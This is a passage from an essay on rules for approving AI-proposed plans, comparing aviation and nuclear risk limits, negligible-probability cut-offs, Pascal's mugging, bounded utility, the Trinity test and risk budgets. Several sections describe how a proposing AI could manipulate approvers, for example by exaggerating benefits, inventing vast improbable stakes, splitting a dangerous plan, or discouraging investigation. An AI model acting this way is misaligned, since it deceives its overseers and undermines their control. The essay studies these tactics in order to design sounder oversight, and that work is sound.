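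The programme would also meet the individual limits after the higher correction for a flawed analysis, which raises each person's chance of dying in the collapse to about 1 in 100 million a year, still far below either limit. But it would fail the expected-value rule, with an average loss of 618 lives. An individual limit is the same however many people are exposed. If everyone on Earth had a 1 in a million chance each year of dying together in one collapse, each person's risk would be at the edge of "broadly acceptable", and the average toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

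The large-accident criterion has the opposite effect. Read literally, it limits only accidents that kill 50 or more people, so it would allow the programme, whose chance of such an accident is about 1 in 100,000 a year. If people tighten the limit in proportion to the death toll, it forbids both the famine and the collapse by wide margins. Most of the disagreement between these limits therefore comes from whether they count risk per person or per event, and from how people extend a figure beyond the accidents it was written for.

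The aviation result is the least meaningful one in the table. Ten years is about 88,000 hours, so a 1 in 10,000 chance over the programme becomes tiny when expressed per hour. But the aviation limit is for the loss of one aircraft. For an aircraft carrying 200 people, that limit allows an average of 0.0000002 deaths per hour, and the famine risk averages about 570 times as many. The reported chance of collapse, 1 in a billion, is the same number as the aviation limit, but they aren't equivalent because the first covers ten years and the second covers one hour.

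Aviation's no-single-failure rule is more useful here. Reviewers could ask whether one wrong rainfall forecast would cause the famine, and whether anything independent of that forecast would prevent it, such as grain stores or a way to stop the programme in mid-season. If the same AI proposes the plan, estimates its risk and watches for trouble, a single mistake about the climate could undermine all three. Under the rule, reviewers would reject this arrangement however small the reported probability was.

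### What the regulators had to work with

The aviation figure began with a known accident rate. Aircraft of the same type then fly millions of hours, so regulators find out fairly soon if their assumptions were too generous. Accordingly, the qualitative definition that goes with the 1 in a billion figure describes a failure that nobody expects to happen during the entire service life of all aircraft of one type.

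Nuclear regulators had much less data, but they still have some. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage in well-known accidents, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, two and a half times the American figure of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is unfair to newer designs, and only one of the five reactors was American, but it shows that people can roughly check a figure of this size against events.

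The weather programme would run only once, so there are no similar programmes whose failures could be used to correct the estimate. Direct tests also cannot show such low rates in advance.

The regulators could also set an upper bound on the harm. Losing an airliner kills a few hundred people, but other aircraft keep flying and investigators can study the wreckage. The NRC measures prompt deaths within a mile of a plant and cancers within ten miles. These limits were designed for accidents that society survives and learns from, so they are little help in judging the risk of one that hardly anyone would survive.

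Engineers can also inspect a reactor or an aircraft, for example by tracing how a pump failure leads to overheating or checking whether two cables run through the same part of the wing. People can inspect parts of an AI's plan this way, such as the aircraft and schedule in a plan to seed clouds. They cannot yet inspect the reasoning of the model that designed the plan, or the climate and societies the plan would affect, in the same way.

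The regulators' numbers are still imprecise. The NRC kept its goals out of licensing because the calculations were too uncertain, even with standard designs and decades of data. An AI's plan has neither, which is a strong reason not to approve or reject it based on a single number.

### What is wrong with a cap

Even a well-founded probability cap ignores benefits. If the British criterion is extended in proportion, it allows an accident of any given size to cause at most 0.01 deaths a year on average. The weather programme would cause 1 death a year through famine and save about 20 lives a year when all goes well. Someone applying the cap would reject the programme even if it saved 2 million lives a year.

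Caps can also rank plans inconsistently. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander made this objection to limits that set a maximum yearly chance for each number of deaths. Such a limit forms a line on a graph, and a plan passes if its whole risk curve stays on or below that line.

The British criterion, extended in proportion to every number of deaths, is such a line. A plan whose only risk is a 1.2 in 10 million yearly chance of killing 100,000 people fails it, although that plan causes an average of 0.012 deaths a year. A plan whose curve follows the line exactly, from one death up to 100,000, passes while causing about 0.12 deaths a year on average, ten times as many.

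These limits can lead officials to approve a procedure that is certain to end in a plan they reject. Suppose that plan A has a 1.5 in 10 million yearly chance of killing 100,000 people and plan B has a 1.5 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 100. Each chance is 50% above the limit, so officials reject both plans. But if they agree to toss a coin and carry out whichever plan it picks, the chance of each accident is halved and the gamble falls within the limits.

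A cap can also make information seem harmful. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, a 1981 paper by A. J. Hogan, J. G. Morris and H. E. Thompson, discusses this fault in methods that look for the best option subject to a limit on the probability of failure. If we ignore the collapse and cap the probability of famine at 1.5 in 10,000 over the whole programme, the reported 1 in 10,000 passes, and the programme is worth 190 lives.

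Suppose a free study will show that the true risk is either 2 in 10,000 or zero, with equal chances. The cap forbids the programme at the higher risk, and the programme is worth 200 lives at zero risk, so the average with the study is 100 lives. The study seems to reduce the expected benefit by 90 lives. Under the expected-value rule there would be no reduction, because the programme is still worth 180 lives at the higher risk and people would go ahead.

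As with some risk-averse rules, anyone who wants a plan approved, including the AI that proposed it, would have a reason to avoid investigating it. Regulators partly prevent this by specifying the analysis an applicant must do before anyone compares the result with a limit. People judging AI plans could likewise decide in advance which studies to require, but anyone writing that list who wants a plan approved would have the same reason to leave studies out.

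### Why people keep using caps

A cap on individual risk protects people who would be sacrificed under an expected-value rule. Suppose a plan would save 1,000 people in a city and give each of 500 villagers a 10% chance of dying within a year. The expected net gain is 950 lives, so the plan passes the expected-value rule. But the villagers' risk is 1,000 times the British upper limit. Many people would say the plan should be rejected, as the limit requires, no matter how many people it would save in the city.

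A cap also applies however large a plan's claimed benefits are, whereas under the expected-value rule an AI can justify almost any risk by exaggerating them. This is a serious advantage when the AI is highly persuasive. The AI could still try to get a lower probability reported, or split one dangerous plan into several that each pass, so the cap depends on a truthful reporter and sensible rules for counting plans.

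The British arrangement partly addresses the objection about benefits, because its upper limits exclude only extreme risks and people weigh costs against safety in the band between the limits. A similar rule for AI plans could cap the risk to each person, then apply expected value or a risk-averse rule to the plans that meet the cap. This would rule out the plan that endangers the villagers, but it would not settle the case of the weather programme, where the risk to each person is tiny and the dispute is about the size of the disaster.

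### Whether the numbers transfer to AI

Recent papers on AI risk mostly discuss whether to build or release a model, not whether to approve a single plan, but the same question about borrowed limits arises. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue for keeping established standards. They note that the first nuclear risk analyses set thresholds that society came to accept, and that safety-critical and defence systems still have to meet them. They believe AI developers have replaced these thresholds with vaguer standards of their own, and that a general-purpose model used in a weapon or another critical system should not be exempt from the established ones.

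The argument for borrowing these limits is persuasive where an AI does a job that already has one. Using a language model in an aircraft's flight controls is no reason to accept more crashes. The argument helps less with a plan to change the weather over 10 million people, because no regulator has set a limit for that.

Other researchers would borrow these industries' methods for assessing risk. Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), propose that assessors trace the paths from an AI system to possible harms, place each harm in a broad band of likelihood and severity, and record their assumptions. Touzet and colleagues, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), compared nuclear power, aviation and three other sectors, and found that all five combined probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events.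 They want the same for AI, but think the guarantees will require new kinds of systems whose safety people can verify, because today's models are produced by training rather than built from a written design.

This finding fits the regulators' documents well. Aviation regulators meant the limit of 1 in a billion to be used with the rule against single failures, and American reactors have containment buildings whatever their calculated risk. Someone who adopted only the numerical limit would lose the safeguards that still work when the risk estimate is wrong.

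The main argument against applying these limits to AI is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes a middle position. It recommends that companies define acceptable levels of risk and use them to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, but base their decisions mainly on those capabilities, because estimates of risk are less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also has companies define risk tiers by capability, and lets them add estimates of risk.

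A truthful reporter would weaken this argument by supplying the missing probabilities. The argument would still have some force, because there would be no record to check those probabilities against for a new kind of plan. Capabilities are not much of a substitute either, because a capable system can propose both harmless and dangerous plans.

People could instead repeat the aviation regulators' reasoning with their own figures. Suppose that basins like this one have suffered a famine of this size about once in 1,000 years. If people let AI plans add 10% to that risk in total, and expect at most 100 plans that could cause a famine, each plan may add a risk of 1 in a million a year. The weather programme's risk is ten times this limit. Every step is open to dispute, but the dispute would at least concern famines in the basin rather than the safety of Concorde.

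The same method fails for the collapse because it sets too loose a limit. No disaster has killed nearly everyone in the roughly 10,000 years since farming began, but by the rule of three, that shows only that the yearly chance is below about 3 in 10,000. A tenth of that, divided among 100 plans, would allow each plan a 3 in 10 million chance of collapse every year, or an average of 2,400 deaths a year. Even a risk 3,000 times the reported one would pass.

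## Whether tiny probabilities of catastrophe may be ignored

Some people would leave the global collapse out of the decision because they think a chance of 1 in a billion is so small that a sensible person treats it as zero. A *negligible-risk cut-off* is a general rule of this kind, under which people ignore any harm whose probability is below a fixed figure. It differs from a probability cap, which people use to rule out risks that are too high.

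Suppose people trust the probability they have. On the reported figures, the collapse accounts for 8 of the 18 deaths that the weather programme causes on average. A cut-off that ignores probabilities below 1 in a million removes those 8 deaths from the calculation and raises the programme's value from 182 lives to 190. People following the expected-value rule would approve it either way. But the same cut-off also removes the collapse at its higher corrected probability of about 1 in 10 million, and there it changes their decision from refusal to approval.

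Giving every probability its full weight is risky too, because any probability above zero can determine the decision if the stakes are large enough. Suppose a collapse would also prevent 10 quadrillion people from being born, and those lives count as much as any others. A 1 in a billion chance of collapse then means a loss of 10 million lives on average, so saving every resident of the basin would only offset that loss.

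### Naming a huge stake

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over his wallet because the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, more than the one he gives up.

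An AI could do the same with a plan that would kill 500 people on average, by claiming that the plan could lead to a discovery that saves 10²⁰ people in the distant future. A truthful reporter may think this absurdly unlikely but can't call it impossible. If it gives a probability of 1 in 10¹⁷, the claim adds 1,000 lives to the plan's expected value, and the plan is approved. The AI could also block a rival's plan by describing an equally unlikely way for it to kill 10²⁰ people. That would add 1,000 expected deaths, more than enough to get the weather programme rejected.

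Pascal's mistake may have been to accept the same probability for promises of every size, even though he had said earlier that the mugger was much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If the reporter's probability falls at least tenfold whenever the claimed stake rises tenfold, the AI gains nothing by exaggerating. But the evidence may not support such a steep fall, and a truthful reporter can't impose one for convenience. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic, and an AI could make that kind of argument without saying anything false.

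### The case for a cut-off

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. He was responding to a puzzle about a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. The chance of winning more than $1,000 is only 1 in 512.

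Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends Bernoulli's answer that tiny probabilities may be ignored, however large the stakes. Monton argues that people who maximize expected utility by pursuing tiny chances of huge gains will very probably end up "poor and on death's door", having gained nothing. He reasons that people live only once, and not long enough to expect such an unlikely gain.

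Supporters of a cut-off disagree about where to put it. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) gives the figures proposed by Monton and by two eighteenth-century writers, Buffon and Condorcet. The table also includes a figure often suggested for negligible risks.

| Cut-off | Where it comes from | Famine, 1 in 10,000 | Collapse, 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | counted, but only just | ignored |
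| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | The extra chance of dying within a day at 47 compared with 37 | counted | ignored |
| 1 in a million | A common figure for negligible risk | counted | ignored |
| About 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | counted | counted |

The highest cut-off is 200 billion times the lowest. Monton thinks each person may choose their own cut-off, within reason. Kosonen finds this less convincing for moral questions, and it would be odd to let one official's temperament determine whether a risk to everyone else counts.

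Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because reasonable people don't worry about dying today. But a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 3.6% over a year, and many 56-year-olds take that risk seriously enough to buy life insurance.

British regulators' "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million a year applies to each person's risk, so it doesn't imply that people may disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) distinguishes accepting a risk from ignoring it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine works well, but that doesn't make the risk negligible.

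A more practical reason to ignore tiny probabilities is to save effort. A reporter could list thousands of far-fetched harms for any plan, and officials have to stop reading somewhere. This justifies using a cut-off to decide what to read first, but not deleting a harm that the reporter has already described and measured.

A more recent defence, Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, distinguishes low chances in the world, such as a long run of tails, from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. It allows people to round down the second kind. That rule would be awkward for the collapse, because most of its corrected probability comes from doubt about the reporter's analysis. People would be discarding the risk because they understood it poorly.

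### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Suppose the reporter breaks the famine down into 1,000 separate causes, each with a 1 in 10 million chance. One might be a failed monsoon in the third year, and another a blight that follows a wet spring. The total chance is still 1 in 10,000, and the famine still causes 10 deaths on average. But a cut-off at 1 in a million would exclude every cause, so the programme would seem to carry no risk of famine. People should ask a reporter to itemize its reasoning, but doing so would contribute to this error.

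Ignoring small probabilities can leave out benefits in the same way. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some huge number. If the top prize is $10 million, the average prize is about $5 million and the worst result is losing a dollar. Yet each result has only about a 1 in 10 million chance, so someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million would ignore every result.

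One repair is to treat equally good or equally bad outcomes as the same outcome, however they come about. The famines from the 1,000 causes would then count as one outcome if each killed exactly 100,000 people. But real death tolls vary. If the toll could be any number from 50,000 to 150,000, with equal chances, each exact toll would have a probability of about 1 in a billion, and the famine would again be ignored.

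*Tail discounting* works better. It means ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a fixed slice of probability at each end. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe this as the more defensible form of the idea, though they eventually reject it. Ignoring the worst one-millionth of the weather programme's probability removes all of the collapse's probability and about 1% of the famine's. The other 99% still counts, however many causes the reporter lists. But the ignored slice contains the cases that a risk-averse rule would give the most weight to, and it would stay the same size if the collapse became a hundred times as likely.

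Tail discounting also doesn't prevent people from dividing a risk among those who bear it. Suppose dust from the programme gives each of the 10 million residents an independent 1 in 2 million chance of dying. If each village considers only the risk to each of its residents, every village can call it negligible. Across the basin, five people die on average, and the chance that at least one dies is over 99%. In a similar example from Kosonen, somebody fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys the excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will probably hit someone.

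Lundgren and Stefánsson pose a dilemma for ignoring risks below a probability cut-off. If people apply the cut-off to each risk separately, they can end up ignoring risks that together make a death nearly certain. If they apply it to the total, they have to add up the risks to everyone, now and later, including those from whatever else people will do. Nobody can do that calculation, and attempting it would use up the effort the cut-off was supposed to save. A capable AI reporter might get further with it than a human regulator, but once it had the total, people would have no reason to ignore the individual risks.

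Terje Aven and Seif replied that the principle is still useful for handling risk in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) is a response to them. The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed ignoring risks that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) gives three arguments against that version too.

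### Other faults in the cut-off

Kosonen compares several ways of discounting small probabilities and finds a serious fault in each.

| Method | What people ignore | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | Outcomes below the cut-off | A safer plan can rank no higher than an otherwise identical one |
| Lexical discounting | The same outcomes, except to break ties | A plan can outrank another that is never worse and sometimes better |
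| State discounting | Ways the world might be that fall below the cut-off | Some versions give circular rankings |
| Tail discounting | The worst and best slices of probability | People can pay to enter a gamble and then pay to leave it |

The fault in naive discounting matters most for AI plans. Suppose an engineer finds a free way to remove the risk of collapse from the weather programme. Officials who use naive discounting would see no improvement. Under lexical discounting, they would choose the safer version only if the two were otherwise equal. If the safer version saved 199 people instead of 200, they would reject it, even though removing the risk saves 8 lives on average.

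State discounting can give a circular ranking. In Kosonen's example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and people ignore anything with a chance below 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise.

- A beats B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 counts and is worth $20.
- B beats C, because C's large prize has only a 1% chance, so people compare $10 with $1.
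- C beats A, because numbers 1 and 2 now produce different pairs of results and have a 1% chance each. People ignore both numbers and compare $1 with nothing.

Tail discounting avoids the circle, but people can get around it with a lottery. Suppose a plan would save 10 people but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 2 million, which is 20 deaths on average. Officials who ignore chances below 1 in a million would still count this one, so they refuse the plan. They are then offered a draw that gives the plan a 1 in 100 chance of going ahead. This lowers the chance of disaster to 1 in 10 million, so they ignore it and approve the draw. If the draw picks the plan, the chance of disaster returns to 1 in 100,000 and they will want to stop it, so they might pay to enter the draw and pay again to get out.

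Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities, even one whose cut-off varies with the context, either still recommends extreme long shots or produces circular preferences.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking risky options, not just those with cut-offs, has at least one of three unattractive features. They begin with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years. The trade seems good, so the person accepts, and the devil keeps offering more trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

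The general argument takes four steps:

1. Start with a good outcome that is certain.
2. Suppose a large enough increase in the size of a payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Each trade can then be an improvement.
3. A limited number of slight falls will bring the probability from 100% down to any figure above zero.
4. If A is better than B whenever a chain of improvements leads from B to A, the last ticket is better than the first.

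Someone who accepts all four steps is *reckless*, meaning they will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast. Rejecting the second step makes a person *timid*, meaning that at some point they will turn down any increase in the payoff, however large, to avoid a slight loss of probability. The only other option is to reject the fourth step and accept that rankings are not transitive.

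Timidity looks unreasonable when we improve a gamble gradually. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of starting, and saves 1,000 people if it does. Engineers redesign it to save 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases when it starts, it saves only 999. The redesign is clearly better. They keep making such changes, each time multiplying the usual number saved by ten and saving one fewer person in the same 1% of cases. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Every change was an improvement, but a timid theory can rank the final machine no higher than the original, because the chance of saving anyone fell from 10% to 9.9%.

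Timid rankings can also depend on places that nobody can affect. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, people can create new lives in our galaxy. Under a timid theory, their best option can depend on what lives might exist in a distant galaxy.

Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person must prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. An AI could then win approval for a plan by claiming that it might produce endless bliss, unless someone proved that such bliss was impossible. Beckstead and Thomas also construct a gamble similar to Bernoulli's coin game. A reckless person must either prefer this gamble to each of its possible prizes or give up another very plausible principle.

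The same argument applies to harms. In a series of plans, the first is certain to kill 10 people, and each later plan has ten times the deaths and 0.999 times the probability of the previous plan. Each plan seems worse than the one before. After eight steps, the plan has a 99.2% chance of killing a billion people, and a ninth step would require more people than there are on Earth. Reaching tiny probabilities this way would require enormous numbers of future people, or people beyond Earth.

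If people count only those now alive, then, they can give the collapse its full weight without becoming alarmingly reckless. A 1 in a billion chance of collapse weighs as much as 8 certain deaths, and a large enough ordinary benefit from the plan can outweigh it. The choice is harder if they also count all the people who might otherwise have lived.

### Wilkinson's defence of long shots

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, still accepts the reckless option, though he admits it is strange. "Fanaticism" is his name for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any certain but modest one. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets, which is certain to save a life, or fund research into a speculative form of computing that might, in the far future, support infinitely many happy lives. Under the expected-value rule, the research is better even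 if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Most people feel that a tiny probability of catastrophe may be ignored, but Wilkinson has evidence that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as on one with a 1 in a million chance. Many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Because these mistakes are serious, the feeling that 1 in a billion is "nothing" is weak evidence that people may ignore it. Alarm at such a risk is also weak evidence that they may not, since someone who can't feel the difference between two small numbers may be alarmed by either.

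Wilkinson also answers the argument that, because nobody can calculate every probability exactly, a sensible rule should let people treat any probability within some small margin of zero as zero. If every rule must allow a margin, then the rule for ignoring probabilities within that margin must allow one too. People could then ignore anything below twice the original margin, then three times, and eventually any probability at all.

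He replies to Monton's point that people live only once. A single life may be too short for long shots to pay off, he says, but the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and if all of them take long shots with high expected value, some will succeed. This is a good reply for charitable research, where a failure costs only the money. It does not justify taking small chances of destroying the world, because after one failure nobody can try again.

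His argument for fanaticism partly follows the same steps as the devil's offers, and he admits that some readers would rather reject the second step than accept fanaticism. He thinks other arguments are stronger. One is that people who avoid fanaticism may have to let events in ancient Egypt affect which option is better today. Another is that they may have to rank two options one way while knowing that they would reverse the ranking if they learned more, whatever they learned.

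Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines arguments of this kind for tiny chances of both disaster and great benefit. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument about remote events against objections from Russell and others. According to a forum *Summary* of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney takes the middle position that a person can rationally either choose the long shot or refuse it. That may be right about individuals. For an approval rule, it means that the people who write the rule have to decide between the two, because otherwise the decision is left to each official.

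### A ceiling on how much a harm can count

A third approach keeps every probability but makes utility *bounded*, which limits how good or bad an outcome can be. Larger harms still count for more, but their weight never reaches a fixed ceiling. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms of expected utility require bounded utility, so this is the orthodox view in decision theory.

One simple formula with a ceiling of M deaths counts a harm that kills N people as:

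N × M / (N + M)

When N and M are far apart, this is almost exactly the smaller of the two. The table shows how three ceilings would affect the collapse and an AI's claim about a harm with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁷.

| Ceiling | Collapse counts as | Average loss from the collapse at 1 in a billion | Most that the AI's claim could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion deaths | 0.89 billion deaths | 0.9 | almost nothing |
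| 10 trillion deaths | just under 8 billion | 8 | 0.0001 |
| 10²⁰ deaths | 8 billion | 8 | 1,000 |

The middle ceiling does what a cut-off was meant to do, but still counts the collapse. The AI gains almost nothing, however large a number it names. It could gain more at higher probabilities, since a claim it gave a 1 in a billion chance could add up to 10,000 expected deaths. But the AI must have found some evidence to give such a claim that probability, and officials could ask what the evidence is.

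Under the low ceiling, a certain loss of 1 billion people counts as 500 million deaths, while a 50% chance of losing 8 billion counts as about 444 million. Officials using it would choose the 50% chance, which kills 4 billion people on average and might kill everyone. With a ceiling of 10 trillion, this problem arises only for losses larger than the current population, but it remains for anyone who thinks a collapse would also prevent trillions of future lives.

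In a stranger example from Kosonen, the world already contains so many miserable lives that utility is close to its lower limit, and adding a vast number more makes hardly any difference. A 50% chance of one extra lollipop could then outweigh an equal chance of all that extra misery. Bounded utility also makes the value of helping people now depend on how well the rest of history went. If historians believe the past was happy enough to put utility near its upper limit, a great benefit to everyone alive would add almost nothing, so an unlikely benefit that adds much value only if the historians are wrong can look better.

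These are serious problems for a complete theory of value. They matter less for an approval rule, which only has to handle the plans people will see. A ceiling well above the world's population gives sensible answers about every disaster that could happen to people now alive, and limits what anyone can achieve by inventing larger ones. But the choice of ceiling also largely determines how much future generations count, so people should make it openly and not leave it to an engineer.

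### Ignoring harms and ignoring benefits

This section has so far treated tiny chances of harm and of benefit the same way. Someone who approves plans might prefer to ignore only the tiny chances of benefit. A one-in-a-billion event will almost certainly not happen, whether it is a huge benefit or a disaster, but when officials ignore the chance of disaster, the danger falls on people who never agreed to it.

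Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against ignoring small chances of harm. If officials ignored any chance below 1 in a million, they would count one plan's 1.1 in a million chance of killing one person but ignore another plan's 0.9 in a million chance of killing 8 billion. They would call the second plan safer, although it would cause 7,200 deaths on average. Ignoring benefits near a cut-off is also arbitrary, but it usually results in a missed opportunity.

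An AI that wants approval also has more reason to exaggerate benefits than harms. Ignoring unlikely benefits removes the easiest way for it to get a bad plan approved. But the AI can still block a rival's plan by describing an unlikely but enormous harm, and this tactic becomes more effective because the rival can no longer answer with an equally unlikely benefit.

The distinction between unlikely harms and unlikely benefits also fails when the benefit is avoiding a disaster. Suppose a plan to deflect asteroids would cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100 million but kill five people in accidents. On average, it would save 80 lives. Officials who ignore unlikely benefits would reject it. If the asteroid defence already existed and somebody proposed dismantling it, the same officials would count the added risk of extinction and reject that too. Whether they chose to have the defence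 would therefore depend on whether it already existed.

To guard against manipulation, an approver may still ignore tiny chances of a great benefit while counting tiny chances of catastrophe, provided that the approver also counts tiny reductions in the chance of catastrophe. The reporter should confirm that people would face the catastrophe if they refused the plan, and describe how the plan would reduce the threat. Officials would then ignore a one-in-a-billion chance that weather modification leads to a golden age, but count a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of collapse. A ceiling on the stakes would limit how large a harm a rival could invent.

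### The Trinity test

The best-known case of people approving a project despite a tiny chance of destroying the world is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Early on, physicists asked whether a bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans. Nautilus reports that Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, two of the project's leaders, decided to continue because Germany might build a bomb first, while trying to quantify the risk.

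The number became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. He told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In Buck's account, he would have stopped the project if that chance was above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in a 1975 letter warning of an "ultimate catastrophe".

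Later accounts disagree on the figure. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of three in a million. In another version of the piece, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he writes that Compton "allegedly" told Buck this.

It is also doubtful that anyone used such a limit. The only evidence for it is one interview, published 14 years after the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote a rebuttal to Dudley. He later told Horgan that he had been completely certain the air would not ignite and had worried only that the bomb's initiator might fail. If the physicists generally agreed with him, they went ahead because they thought the disaster was impossible, and nobody had to decide whether three in a million was low enough.

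The story has nonetheless returned in arguments about AI. In 2025 Max Tegmark, one of the two people who found the flaw in the collider safety case, and three of his students at MIT urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a highly advanced AI escapes human control. Asking for the calculation is reasonable whatever Compton said in 1959, but adopting his supposed limit is much harder to defend.

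Compton compared the risk with a Nazi victory, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test in July 1945. Even if a three-in-a-million risk had been acceptable to stop Hitler, refusing the test no longer meant risking his victory. About 2.3 billion people were then alive, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to around 7,000 expected deaths. With 8 billion people, it would amount to 24,000. The weather programme would easily meet a three-in-a-million limit, even at the higher corrected probability of collapse.

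## Approving many plans

The Trinity test was a single decision, but people who approve AI plans will apply the same rule many times. A risk that seems tolerable once may be too high to accept repeatedly. If they approved 10,000 plans that each had a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the chance that one of the plans would do so would be about 3%.

### How small risks add up

Suppose people approve n independent plans, each with a probability p of causing a famine. One plan avoids a famine with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one famine is:

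1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses the weather programme's figure of 1 in 10,000.

| Plans approved | Chance of at least one famine | Average number of famines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Each of these plans would meet a cap of 1 in 5,000, but officials who looked only at the cap would miss the total risk. The expected-value rule doesn't have this problem with famines, because a long series of weather programmes saves far more people than its famines kill. Thoma's case for judging choices in aggregate supports accepting that trade-off. But a collapse would end the series, so later programmes couldn't make up for the loss.

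### Setting and sharing a risk budget

A *risk budget* is a total probability of harm that people allow over many plans and divide among them. If people allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of famine over 10,000 plans, an equal share is about 1 in 10 million per plan. The weather programme would use a thousand times its share.

Whether a total risk budget of 1 in 1,000 is sensible depends on the harm. If each plan saves 200 people, the series saves 2 million, which would outweigh as many as 20 famines, so the budget is 20,000 times too strict for famine. For the collapse, the same benefits justify a total risk of only 1 in 4,000 (2 million divided by 8 billion), so the budget is four times too loose. People therefore need a separate budget for each harm event.

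Officials also need a way to divide the total risk they allow among plans. With *equal shares*, every plan gets the same limit. With *proportional shares*, a plan's limit depends on how many people it would save. In this series, each life saved adds 1 in 2 billion to the limit. With a *running account*, officials subtract each approved plan's risk from the total and stop approving plans when nothing is left. The table applies all three methods to a risk budget for famine.

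| Plan | Risk of famine | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Running account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 2 people | 1 in 20 million | approve | refuse | approve, uses 0.005% |
| Weather programme, saves 200 | 1 in 10,000 | refuse | refuse | approve, uses 10% |
| Saves 20,000 people | 1 in 200,000 | refuse | approve | approve, uses 0.5% |

Equal shares are simple but wasteful, because most plans use far less than their share while a few very good ones need more. Making each plan's share proportional to its benefit fixes this, and is equivalent to using the expected-value rule with a famine counted as 2 billion deaths instead of 100,000. But officials then have to forecast the benefits of the whole series of plans, and an AI can get a larger share by exaggerating its plan's benefit.

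A running account needs no forecast and wastes none of the risk budget, but it gives an advantage to plans submitted early. Ten weather programmes would use up the whole budget, and officials would then have to refuse the eleventh plan even if it would save a million people. A better version also requires a minimum benefit for each unit of risk, and raises that minimum as the remaining budget shrinks.

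Returning a plan's share of the risk to the account once the plan has ended safely can defeat the account's purpose. That plan's risk has passed, but the risks of successive plans accumulate. If officials use up a new allowance of 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance of at least one famine over a century is about 9.5%.

### What shared causes do to the total

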